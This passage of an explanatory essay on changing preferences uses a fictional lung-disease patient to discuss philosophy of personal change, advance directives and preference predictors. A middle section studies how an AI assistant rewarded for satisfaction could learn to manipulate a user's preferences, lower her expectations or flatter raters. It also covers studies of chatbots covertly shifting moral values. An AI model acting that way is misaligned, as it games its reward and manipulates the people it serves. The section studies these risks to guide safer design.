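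If experience makes a preference better informed, Marta's present preferences have an advantage, since she has been both healthy and ill. But the advantage is limited, because she can infer little about life on a ventilator from her illness so far, and her memory of health may mislead her. The dialysis patients overestimated how happy they would have been without kidney disease, although most of them had presumably once been well.

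Paul's argument also applies to recovery. Marta has never regained her mobility after a grave illness while holding the priorities she has now, and she may be as unable to imagine that life as her healthy self was to imagine this one. If not knowing what illness is like discredits a healthy person's fear of it, then not knowing what recovery is like should count against a sick person's indifference to the clinic.

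Paul wonders whether Dracula's bite has twisted the vampires' desires. Even if they are all sincere and all agree, we couldn't tell whether they had discovered something good about drinking blood or had merely come to like it. The same question arises about Marta. If she has found that needing help with washing is less humiliating than she feared, she has learned something that could inform a healthy person's choices too. But if illness has simply made her stop caring about hills, she hasn't learned anything about them, so her new preference doesn't correct the old one, though it isn't mistaken either.

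Carel and colleagues suggest telling newly diagnosed patients that most people with a chronic condition adapt and live meaningful, mostly happy lives. On a strict reading of Paul, this advice is nearly useless, because a patient can't learn from other people's reports what the illness will be like for *her*. But Carel and colleagues think Paul's standard for knowledge is rather high. A patient who expects only misery can learn something from the statistics without knowing exactly what her days will be like. She should also be told that pain may be an exception to this pattern of adaptation.

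### Desires left behind

Marta's son also argues that her thirty years as a keen hillwalker should count for something against a few months.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether it is irrational to ignore what one used to want. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if she still feels like it then. Other desires are not conditional on this. Parfit imagines that he works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a preservation fund. Throughout those years, he wants Venice to survive and wants to be one of its saviours, even if he later stops caring. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop caring. Parfit asks whether he still has a reason to pay.

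On one theory of self-interest, he should do whatever best fulfils all his desires over his whole life. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, fifty years of wanting to save Venice may outweigh anything he will want in the few years he has left. If so, it would be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to pay and never will again.

That is hard to believe. But if he can ignore his past desires because he doesn't have them now, it is unclear why he must give weight to his future desires, which he doesn't have now either.

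Parfit considers the reply that some people lose a desire because they change their minds. If Marta used to think that only an active life was worth living and now thinks she was wrong, she can reasonably disregard wishes that depended on that belief. Parfit makes an exception for people who see their own change as a corruption. If Marta said, "I've given up, and I'm ashamed of it," she would have a reason to give more weight to what she used to value. Her son can't supply this reason by being ashamed on her behalf, because the exception depends on the person herself still believing in her old ideals, even if she cares about them less.

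Many desires fade without any change of mind. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. Marta may feel the same about hills. She still thinks hill walking is a fine thing to do, but her attention is now on other things. It is hard to believe that her old wish gives her a strong reason to go to the clinic, or that Parfit's gave him a strong reason to keep writing poems.

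Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he thinks those later values are worthless, he can't sensibly give them the same weight as his present ones. Similarly, if a healthy person expects illness to lower her standards and thinks that would be a mistake, she can reasonably plan by her present standards. But if she expects illness to make her wiser, and can predict what she will then believe, she has in effect already changed her mind.

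Philosophers disagree about whether desires a person no longer has still matter. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk, argues by contrast that fulfilling a past desire the person has since lost does not make them better off, and that even people who equate well-being with fulfilled desires must accept this.

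### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise. He treats a person as a kind of corporation made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self is its chief executive and decides on behalf of them all. She uses her own current beliefs, which should already take account of what her earlier selves knew. But for each outcome she averages the utilities of all the selves, where a utility is a number for how much a self values that outcome:

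group utility = (weight of self 1 × its utility) + (weight of self 2 × its utility) + …

The weights add up to 1. In the toy model, Marta's earlier self scores the clinic 5.4 and home 5.0, while her present self scores them 5.8 and 7.0. Her change is lasting, so suppose her future self agrees with her present self.

| How Marta sets the weights | Weight of her earlier self | Clinic | Home | Choice |
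|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self doesn't count | 0 | 5.80 | 7.00 | Home |
| Past, present and future count equally | 0.33 | 5.67 | 6.33 | Home |
| The point at which the options tie | 0.75 | 5.50 | 5.50 | Either |
| By years: thirty with the old priorities, three with the new | 0.91 | 5.44 | 5.18 | Clinic |

Marta's earlier self only slightly preferred the clinic, while her present self strongly prefers home, so the earlier preference would need more than three-quarters of the weight to prevail. Weighting preferences by the number of years they were held, as in Parfit's Venice case, would give it that much. Pettigrew instead suggests giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories and values. By that standard, Marta's earlier self would have a modest share.

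Pettigrew thinks we can owe our past selves some consideration if we have benefited from their sacrifices. This is his reply to the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to decide on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew gives the case of Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and has since died. It seems reasonable for Roshni to consider her grandmother's wishes when deciding whether to go to university. Similarly, some of the strength Marta now has for her grandchildren may come from years of exercises that she disliked and did only so that she could keep walking. On this view, she might owe that earlier self some consideration, though not necessarily enough to change her decision.

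Pettigrew also warns against finding a change of values where there is none. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values are the same as ever and that fear is interfering with how he acts on them. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican. She is fatally injured on the way home and also asks for a priest, but Pettigrew thinks her values have changed. This distinction is much like the one between a passing state and a lasting change. It is also easy to abuse, since people who share someone's old values will be tempted to attribute any departure from them to fear.

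The theory has several problems:

- *The weights are largely up to the chooser.* Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory therefore gives little practical guidance. Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours his present values, partly because they are closer to him. But Fernanda wants the portraits now and will later prefer charity. Burri thinks we could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory can accommodate that too, so it doesn't tell us which weights to use.
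- *Different selves may not share a scale.* Multiplying all the earlier Marta's scores by three would leave her preferences exactly as they were, with the clinic at 16.2 and home at 15.0. But the options would then tie when she had half the weight instead of three-quarters. Recalibration causes a similar problem for questionnaires. Pettigrew discusses several ways of putting selves on a common scale, but the calculation depends on one of them being right.
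- *The result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes.* Pettigrew describes two friends deciding whether to see a film that might be a biopic or a political drama. Each gives 3 to the kind she likes, −5 to the other and 0 to staying at home. Each is 75% sure that it is the kind she likes, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, and the average favours going. But if they average their scores for each kind of film first, both kinds get −1 and they should stay at home. The same can happen within one life when a person's values change along with her beliefs. Pettigrew's remedy is to use the most detailed description that still makes a difference to what the person values.

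Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires giving all of a person's selves equal weight. A person whose past and future selves kept overriding her current preferences could feel alienated from her own decisions. Marta might well feel this if she were packing for the clinic to satisfy the hillwalker she used to be.

### Who decides?

Marta and her son are arguing about several questions. One is who is better informed. Marta knows more than he does about living with her illness, although a respiratory nurse may know more than either of them about what to expect next year. Another is what would be best for Marta, which depends partly on whether desires she no longer has still count and whether contentment can make up for lost abilities. A third is who has the right to decide, which the answers to the first two don't settle.

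In ordinary medical ethics, Marta has that right. If she can understand her options, weigh them and communicate a choice, she can refuse the clinic even if her doctor and her son think she is making a mistake. A change of values does not take away her ability to decide, though severe depression or delirium may. Her right to refuse treatment does not entitle her to any treatment she likes.

Bill's case shows why it helps to separate these questions. Pettigrew thinks Bill should not call for a priest. A nurse might agree, but if Bill is able to decide and asks for a priest, she should still send for one. Pettigrew's weights are also advice for the person choosing. Nothing in his theory entitles a relative or a doctor to weigh the preferences for that person and act on the result.

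Marta's earlier preferences can still be useful to her. Her son can remind her how much she loved the hills and ask whether she is sure. She may be glad he asked and still make the same choice.

It is less clear whether she could have bound herself in advance. Suppose that in March she made her son promise to take her to the clinic whatever she said later. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to the self at a particular time. Her son might respect her autonomy by keeping the promise if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but he would be taking away her present self's options if it belongs to each self. Medical practice generally follows the present self's wishes for as long as she can decide. Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about how far earlier wishes should govern the care of people with dementia, who may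 no longer be able to decide.

Asking whether Marta would approve afterwards doesn't help much either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggested such a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. Under their test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it influences are happy with it, "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew describes a case where this fails. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child. He comes to love the child. When he learns what the government did, he is glad of it, but only because adopting changed what he values. Similarly, if Marta's son wore her down until she went to the clinic, and she came to love walking again, her gratitude would not show that he had any right to pressure her.

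## What happens when an assistant can change the preferences it serves?

Marta's son could wear her down until she wanted what he wants for her. An assistant that talks to her every day could do the same, and its developers might reward it for this without meaning to. If they train it to satisfy her preferences and its conversations can change those preferences, it can score well by making her easier to satisfy.

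*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematics of this problem and compares eight possible training objectives, none of which works well in every case.

### A reward function that can move

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action affects the next state. The reward function itself never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process consists of:

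- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible "cognitive states" of the user, θ, which include anything that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions open to the system, a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next s *and* the next θ, given the present ones and the action
- a separate reward function for each θ.

In simplified notation, R(a; θ) is the score of action a by the standards of θ. The same action can therefore have several scores.

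Carroll and colleagues include moods and beliefs in θ because current reward-learning methods can't reliably separate them from preferences. A night of pain, a corrected belief and a lasting change of values would all change Marta's θ. The framework therefore doesn't specify which of her changes are real.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" calls a process normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function the user could come to have. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores this at −100, so by his present standards the system should never show him such content. As a believer, he would score it at +100, and by those standards the system should always show it. Adding Bob's current reward function to the description of the state does not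 help, because someone still has to decide whose standards apply at each step.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what happens to θ under a policy with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it changes the course of θ. This definition includes side effects, so a system can influence someone without aiming to. But it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means. If Marta's assistant never mentions the clinic, its silence may also affect what she wants.

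### Talking Marta down

Suppose it is March again, and Marta still wants rehabilitation. Supporting it earns the assistant 5 points per step by her present standards. The assistant could instead talk her into expecting less from life. She would dislike this at first, so the assistant would lose 2 points once, but it would then earn 8 per step by her new, lower standards. These numbers are invented.

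| Steps | Supporting rehabilitation | Lowering her expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 70 |

Over three steps, rehabilitation scores one point higher. Over four, lowering her expectations scores two points higher, and its lead grows by three points with each further step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a user with two possible reward functions, when outcomes involve no chance and the change from one function to the other cannot be undone. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best the system can get without it, then a system that adds up rewards as the user experiences them will have an influence incentive once it plans far enough ahead.

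Developers might therefore want to train the assistant to look only a few steps ahead. This would stop it from learning slow forms of persuasion and discourage forms that reduce its reward at first. But the assistant would also fail to account for long-term harm. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but these may bring other problems, such as strategies that make people addicted.

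Like Pettigrew's averaging, the calculation assumes that Marta's earlier and later selves share a scale. If her later 8 is worth only 4 on her old scale, rehabilitation scores higher over any number of steps. Her present self could also try to block the change by exaggerating. If she scored the first conversation at −20 instead of −2, lowering her expectations would earn only 4 points over four steps. But her later self could exaggerate too, and Carroll and colleagues see no natural end to this contest.

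### What a satisfaction score rewards

Research on response shift suggests a particular way this could go wrong. The account below is an inference from combining the two lines of work, not an experimental finding.

In the toy model, Marta rated her life 7.0 with her new weights, before any recalibration. One assistant might help her get treatment that raises her mobility from 3 to 6. Mobility has a weight of 0.2, so her rating would rise by 0.6, to 7.6. Another assistant might persuade her to compare herself with the sickest people on the ward, which lowers her standard for mobility by three points. Her rating would also rise to 7.6, although she could walk no further than before.

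If developers reward reported satisfaction, both assistants receive the same reward. The second may have had a much easier job, since changing how someone describes her life can take less effort than improving it. Trial-and-error training could therefore teach an assistant to induce recalibration, and developers could not distinguish this from real help by the score alone. They could use a walking test in this case, but there is no such test for loneliness or fear.

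If the assistant learned from Marta's choices, which recalibration doesn't affect, it would lose part of this incentive. But it could still gain by changing her priorities, for example by persuading her to care most about whatever is easiest to provide.

### Eight objectives

Comparing the eight objectives requires a few more numbers in Marta's example. Suppose every step spent lowering her expectations scores −2 by her present standards and 8 by the lowered ones. Rehabilitation scores 5 by her present standards and 1 by the lowered ones. Doing nothing scores 0 by both. Only the assistant's persuasion can change her standards, and the change is permanent.

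| Objective | What the assistant maximizes | Best course over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R(aₜ; θₜ), with each step scored by her standards at the time | Lowering expectations, 22 to 20 |
| Final reward | Sum of R(aₜ; θₕ), where θₕ is how she ends up | Lowering expectations, 32 to 20 |
| Initial reward | Sum of R(aₜ; θ₀), where θ₀ is how she started | Rehabilitation, 20 to −8 |
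| Natural-shift reward | Sum of R(aₜ; θ), weighted by how likely each θ would be at that time without the assistant | Rehabilitation, 20 to −8 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time sum, using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | Rehabilitation |
| Myopic reward | R(aₜ; θₜ) for the present step only | Rehabilitation, 5 to −2 at the first step |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R(aₜ; θ*), where θ* is a set of standards the developers choose | Depends on θ* |
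| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must do at least as well as inaction by every θ | Rehabilitation, or a mixture of the two |

Most of these objectives favor rehabilitation here, but each of them fails in other circumstances.

*Real-time reward* seems natural, since the person living through each moment judges it. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks over time come close to it. *Final reward* is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but the assistant can influence that later judgment. Even over a single step, lowering Marta's expectations would earn 8 rather than 5. The usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective because raters compare replies after reading them, and a reply can win by flattering the rater or hiding its faults. The raters aren't the later users, so this training is more likely to teach a chatbot a general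 habit of pleasing people than a plan for changing Marta.

*Initial reward* removes the incentive to talk Marta down, but it can cause preference lock-in, where a system keeps serving a person's old preferences and may hold the person to them. Suppose the developers no longer assume that only persuasion can change Marta, and she freely comes to care more about her family. She now scores rehabilitation at 1 and staying at home at 8. The assistant still uses her old scores of 5 and −2, so it keeps pushing rehabilitation. If patients do better in rehabilitation when they want it, the assistant would even gain by talking her back into her old priorities.

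Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose developers record Charlie's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, although he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept him in the same frame of mind. Keswani and colleagues cite simulations in which a fixed reward model led to misaligned behavior after people's preferences shifted. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalized assistant still aims to satisfy the preferences it has currently inferred, so personalization is not enough to prevent lock-in.

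Maximizing a person's initial reward can also move them away from the preferences that reward represents. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become one. He hates the life, scoring it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

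*Natural-shift reward* is meant to avoid lock-in by using the standards a person would probably have had without the assistant. But it can ignore the person's actual standards. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Marta would have come to expect less without the assistant. Rehabilitation then scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, while lowering her expectations scores 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 8 = 4.0. The assistant would lower her expectations even if she was still determined to walk.

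*Constrained real-time reward* rules out every policy that changes the course of Marta's standards, for better or worse. It allows rehabilitation in the example only because rehabilitation doesn't affect them there. In reality, she might meet people at the clinic who manage hills with an oxygen bottle, and start hoping for more. The constraint would then forbid the assistant from supporting rehabilitation. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, inaction is the only policy this objective allows.

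*Myopic reward* ignores later effects, as any short horizon does. If telling Marta that she'll be walking by spring would please her enough to score 6 today, the assistant would tell her, even if that left her worse off in April. *Privileged reward* works if the developers choose the right standards, perhaps those Marta would hold if she were calm and fully informed. But they would first have to decide which of her selves should have authority, a question philosophers have not settled.

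*ParetoUD*, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, has two conditions. A policy must be unambiguously desirable, meaning that its total score is at least as high as that of inaction by every reward function the user could come to have. It must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy that meets the first condition is better by one reward function and at least as good by the rest. Carroll and colleagues mainly worry that this is too cautious. If the assistant could only talk Marta down or do nothing, it would have to do nothing, because four steps of talking her down score −8 by her present standards.

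When rehabilitation is also available, ParetoUD can be too permissive. Suppose the assistant supports rehabilitation for two steps and lowers her expectations for two. This scores 10 − 4 = 6 by her present standards and 2 + 16 = 18 by the lowered ones. Both totals are better than the 0 for inaction, and no other policy improves one without reducing the other. ParetoUD therefore permits the assistant to spend half its time lowering her expectations, because the good it does in the other half makes up for it. ParetoUD guarantees that the assistant is no worse overall than having no assistant, by any of her standards, but it doesn't rule out manipulation.

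### When is it legitimate to change someone's values?

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on the rewards could be right in every case. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her, even on days when she'll be tired. The states, actions and rewards match Bob's exactly, so an objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would be happier with the trainer's nudges than with the conspiracy theories.

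How the change came about seems to be what matters. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) opens a series of essays in which Ammann treats legitimacy as a matter of the process of change, whatever values the person ends up with. She asks how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. In one of her examples, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about it. This case is less clear because nobody forces Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to change, and the company's interests shaped the recommendations.

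An assistant that Marta talks to every day is probably most like Finley's recommender. She can close the app, but she may not notice how often the assistant steers the conversation towards accepting her condition.

According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in a person's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant can prevent legitimate changes by defining a person's values too narrowly. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that explicit measures focus our attention on what they capture and make it harder to notice what they leave out. If Marta's assistant reports her step count every evening, she may keep thinking of a good day as one with more steps. This would be a form of lock-in even if the assistant never tried to persuade her.

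Good palliative counselling is a hard case for any rule against influence, because it often changes what patients expect. A counsellor might gently tell Marta that she is unlikely to walk in the hills again. The conversation is painful, but she later finds more to enjoy in the life she has. The rewards from this counselling could be the same as those from the manipulative assistant, with −2 at first and 8 per step afterwards.

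The process can still be very different. The counsellor tells Marta what is true as far as anyone knows. Marta can disagree, change the subject or ask another doctor, and the counsellor will help her get to the clinic if she still wants to go. An assistant trying to raise its score might exaggerate her prognosis or stop mentioning the clinic. Some of what a counsellor changes may also be beliefs rather than values, as when Marta's doctor corrected her hopes for the clinic.

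Ammann's test does not fit counselling perfectly, because Marta may not have asked for the news and can't unlearn it. If legitimacy required her to be able to reverse every step, honest doctors would often fail the test. It seems more reasonable to require that she can question what she hears and decide how much to hear at once. Ammann also accepts that her standard would sometimes rule out changes people would be glad of, and thinks avoiding much worse outcomes justifies this.

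### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on Carroll and colleagues' framework but argues that trying to avoid influence is a mistake, because any system people use regularly will affect what they want. It also argues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and says that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. That last claim is slightly too strong. Inaction always meets the first condition, since it is compared with itself, but it fails the second if another policy is better by one reward function and no worse by any other, as rehabilitation is in Marta's example.

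Kanwal and Tran would let an assistant pursue a person's well-being within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence:* it should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments.
- *Reflective endorsement:* looking back, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence:* it may shift her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity:* it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
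- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward and Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges. An assistant could talk Marta into expecting less, and she might well be content with the result. The other constraints would have to prevent this. Epistemic integrity would rule out lying about her prognosis but allow a counsellor to tell her the truth. An assistant could still influence her a great deal by choosing which truths to mention.

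For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance at each step between the preferences expected with the assistant and those expected under a baseline policy. They limit both the distance at any one step and the sum across steps. Suppose the assistant lowers the weight Marta gives to mobility from 0.6 to 0.2, and it would have stayed at 0.6 under the baseline. The distance is 0.4 per step, or 1.6 over four steps, which would exceed a limit of 1 on the sum.

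The limit on each step restricts the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. A shift within the limit could happen overnight. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to push Marta's weight up or down by 0.3 would count as having no influence.

The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is no intervention, an honest counsellor who moved Marta's weight to 0.2 would break the limit too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. A developer could similarly compare Marta's assistant with a good palliative nurse. The counsellor would then be within the limit, but someone would have to estimate what Marta would have come to want under such a nurse's care. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the limits for later research.

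### Do chatbots change people's values?

Chatbots can change people's moral judgements when instructed to do so. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to shift their ratings. For four other acts, they talked with another chatbot about unrelated matters.

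| Average rating, from 1 to 9 | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

Ratings of the other four acts did not change significantly. The persuading chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. This is only indirect evidence, since people can like someone even when they notice that person is trying to persuade them.

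Most assistants have no instructions to change anyone's morals, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested something closer to that ordinary use. In this preregistered experiment, 200 US adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The control group read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had written.

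Compared with the control group, people who had talked to any of the three models gave more priority to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to values that concern other people. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, it had shrunk to almost nothing. People's opinions of the models did not predict how far their values shifted.

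Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, while Rahman and colleagues moved on to a new dilemma. Because the studies measured different kinds of persistence, they don't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts and accidental influence fades. Neither study involved patients or followed people through months of conversations with the same assistant. Neither trained a chatbot on users' satisfaction to see whether it would learn to change their values, as Carroll and colleagues argue it could.

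Even a brief shift in a patient's values could matter if an assistant asks about them before the shift fades. Marta's choice between the clinic and home is partly a choice between her own mobility and time with her family. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ten minutes of neutral conversation shifted people towards personal goals. If a conversation with the assistant did the same to Marta, and the assistant then asked what mattered most to her, it could record a temporary preference that it had caused.

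## What can be inferred for patients who can no longer speak for themselves?

Suppose Marta wrote an advance directive ten years ago, when she was healthy and spent most weekends in the hills. It tells doctors not to prolong her life if she can no longer walk or wash without help. Lung disease later put her in that condition, but she often said that her grandchildren made her life well worth living. She never changed the directive. Now a stroke has left her unable to understand questions, and she has pneumonia. Her doctors must decide whether to put her on a ventilator.

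Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key medical decisions when these arise. They set out the order in which those deciding for the patient should usually proceed:

1. Follow any wishes about treatment that the patient expressed while she could still decide, ideally in a directive.
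2. If there are none, use *substituted judgement*: work out from her values and past choices what she would decide now if she could.
3. If nobody knows enough about her for that, act in her *best interests*, meaning whatever would benefit her most.

For Marta, the first rule counts against the ventilator, while the second may favour it.

Funer and Hempeler put expressed wishes first partly because they are better evidence than anything inferred. They also quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". On this view, Marta made a decision when she signed her directive, and doctors who follow it carry out that decision. This gives an old directive some authority even if she later changed her mind, much as an outdated will still determines who inherits. But following an outdated directive could end a life the patient had come to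 enjoy, a risk that doesn't arise with a will. The law also varies, and *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a country where doctors deciding on resuscitation have no legal duty to follow a patient's advance care plan and must consider her best interests.

### Directives and dementia

The best-known dispute about old directives concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia.

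Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which depend on a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole good. Treatment would serve Margo's experiential interests. But he thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their convictions, and Margo could no longer form convictions about her life as a whole. He therefore concluded that she had no new convictions to weigh against her earlier decision, and that respecting her autonomy meant following the directive.

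Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes and care less about its overall shape than Dworkin supposed. People who sign directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they can't correct a mistake once the dementia has advanced. The patient with dementia can still enjoy things and suffer. Dresser would put these present interests first and treat Margo.

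Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position in 1999, arguing that a person can lose the ability to plan her life and still value things. Someone who values something thinks she is right to want it, and her self-respect may depend on living up to it. One man with Alzheimer's disease took great pride in helping with a psychologist's research, and thought it far more worthwhile than the activities at his day centre. He couldn't have organized the research himself, but other people could help him take part. Jaworska thinks respect for autonomy requires this kind of help as long as someone can still value things. Her argument doesn't cover patients who feel pleasure and pain but no longer value anything, so for them the choice is again between Dworkin's view and Dresser's.

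Marta's case differs from Margo's because Marta's values changed before she lost the capacity to decide. Dworkin's argument seems to favour her later values, since they were her most recent convictions about what makes her life good. Dresser might also favour treatment, if Marta could still enjoy her family's company afterwards. Her doctors' harder problem is establishing that her values had changed, and that the change extended to accepting a ventilator.

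### Predicting from people like her

Many patients leave no directive, and relatives often find it distressing to decide for them. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to help. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, health and values, and ask which treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) gives the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, whose doctors must decide whether to admit her to intensive care.

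Rid and Wendler suggested that the result could inform the discussion, serve as a default unless a relative objects, or serve as a stronger default that only compelling reasons could override. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want doctors to use such a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide.

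Critics objected that respecting Marta means deciding for *her* reasons, and that what other women of her age want is not one of them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version based on the patient's own records. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect the patient's emails, posts, health records and interviews, ideally with permission she gave in advance. She might also have answered a series of invented treatment choices.
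2. They fine-tune a language model on this material, which means continuing the training of an existing model so that its replies become more like hers. They can give some sources more weight than others.
3. Doctors or relatives describe the decision to the model, which outputs a predicted preference and possibly reasons for it.
4. They consider this alongside other evidence and remain responsible for the decision.

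In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add that the model should predict what fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would actually have chosen something else. If a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse a drip, the model should disregard that fear. Developers would then have to separate her values from passing states in old records, without being able to ask her again once those states had passed.

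As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either predictor on patients who had lost capacity. In the closest study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke's team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, one used information likely to be in health records, and one added more detail about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. None was a language model fine-tuned on someone's messages. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed or formally tested a model of that kind, and in September Wilkinson and colleagues still listed accuracy among the open questions.

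### How accurate are relatives?

The case for both predictors rests largely on how poorly relatives predict what patients want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Patients said what they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates (the people who would decide for them) tried to predict their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of responses, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

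Later papers don't always report this accurately. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) says accuracy "rarely" exceeds 68%, which makes an average sound almost like a maximum. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) write that surrogates are wrong in a third to a half of cases, and later that they are "no more reliable than chance". The "half" may come from a separate study in which surrogates predicted patients' wishes about taking part in research and were right only slightly more than half the time.

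Whether 68% is better than chance depends on what share of patients want the treatment. If half want it, flipping a coin would be right 50% of the time. If 80% want it, and surrogates say yes 80% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patient, they will agree with the patient in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Always saying yes would do better, at 80%. The 70.6% from Starke's team is likewise hard to judge without knowing the share of participants who wanted resuscitation.

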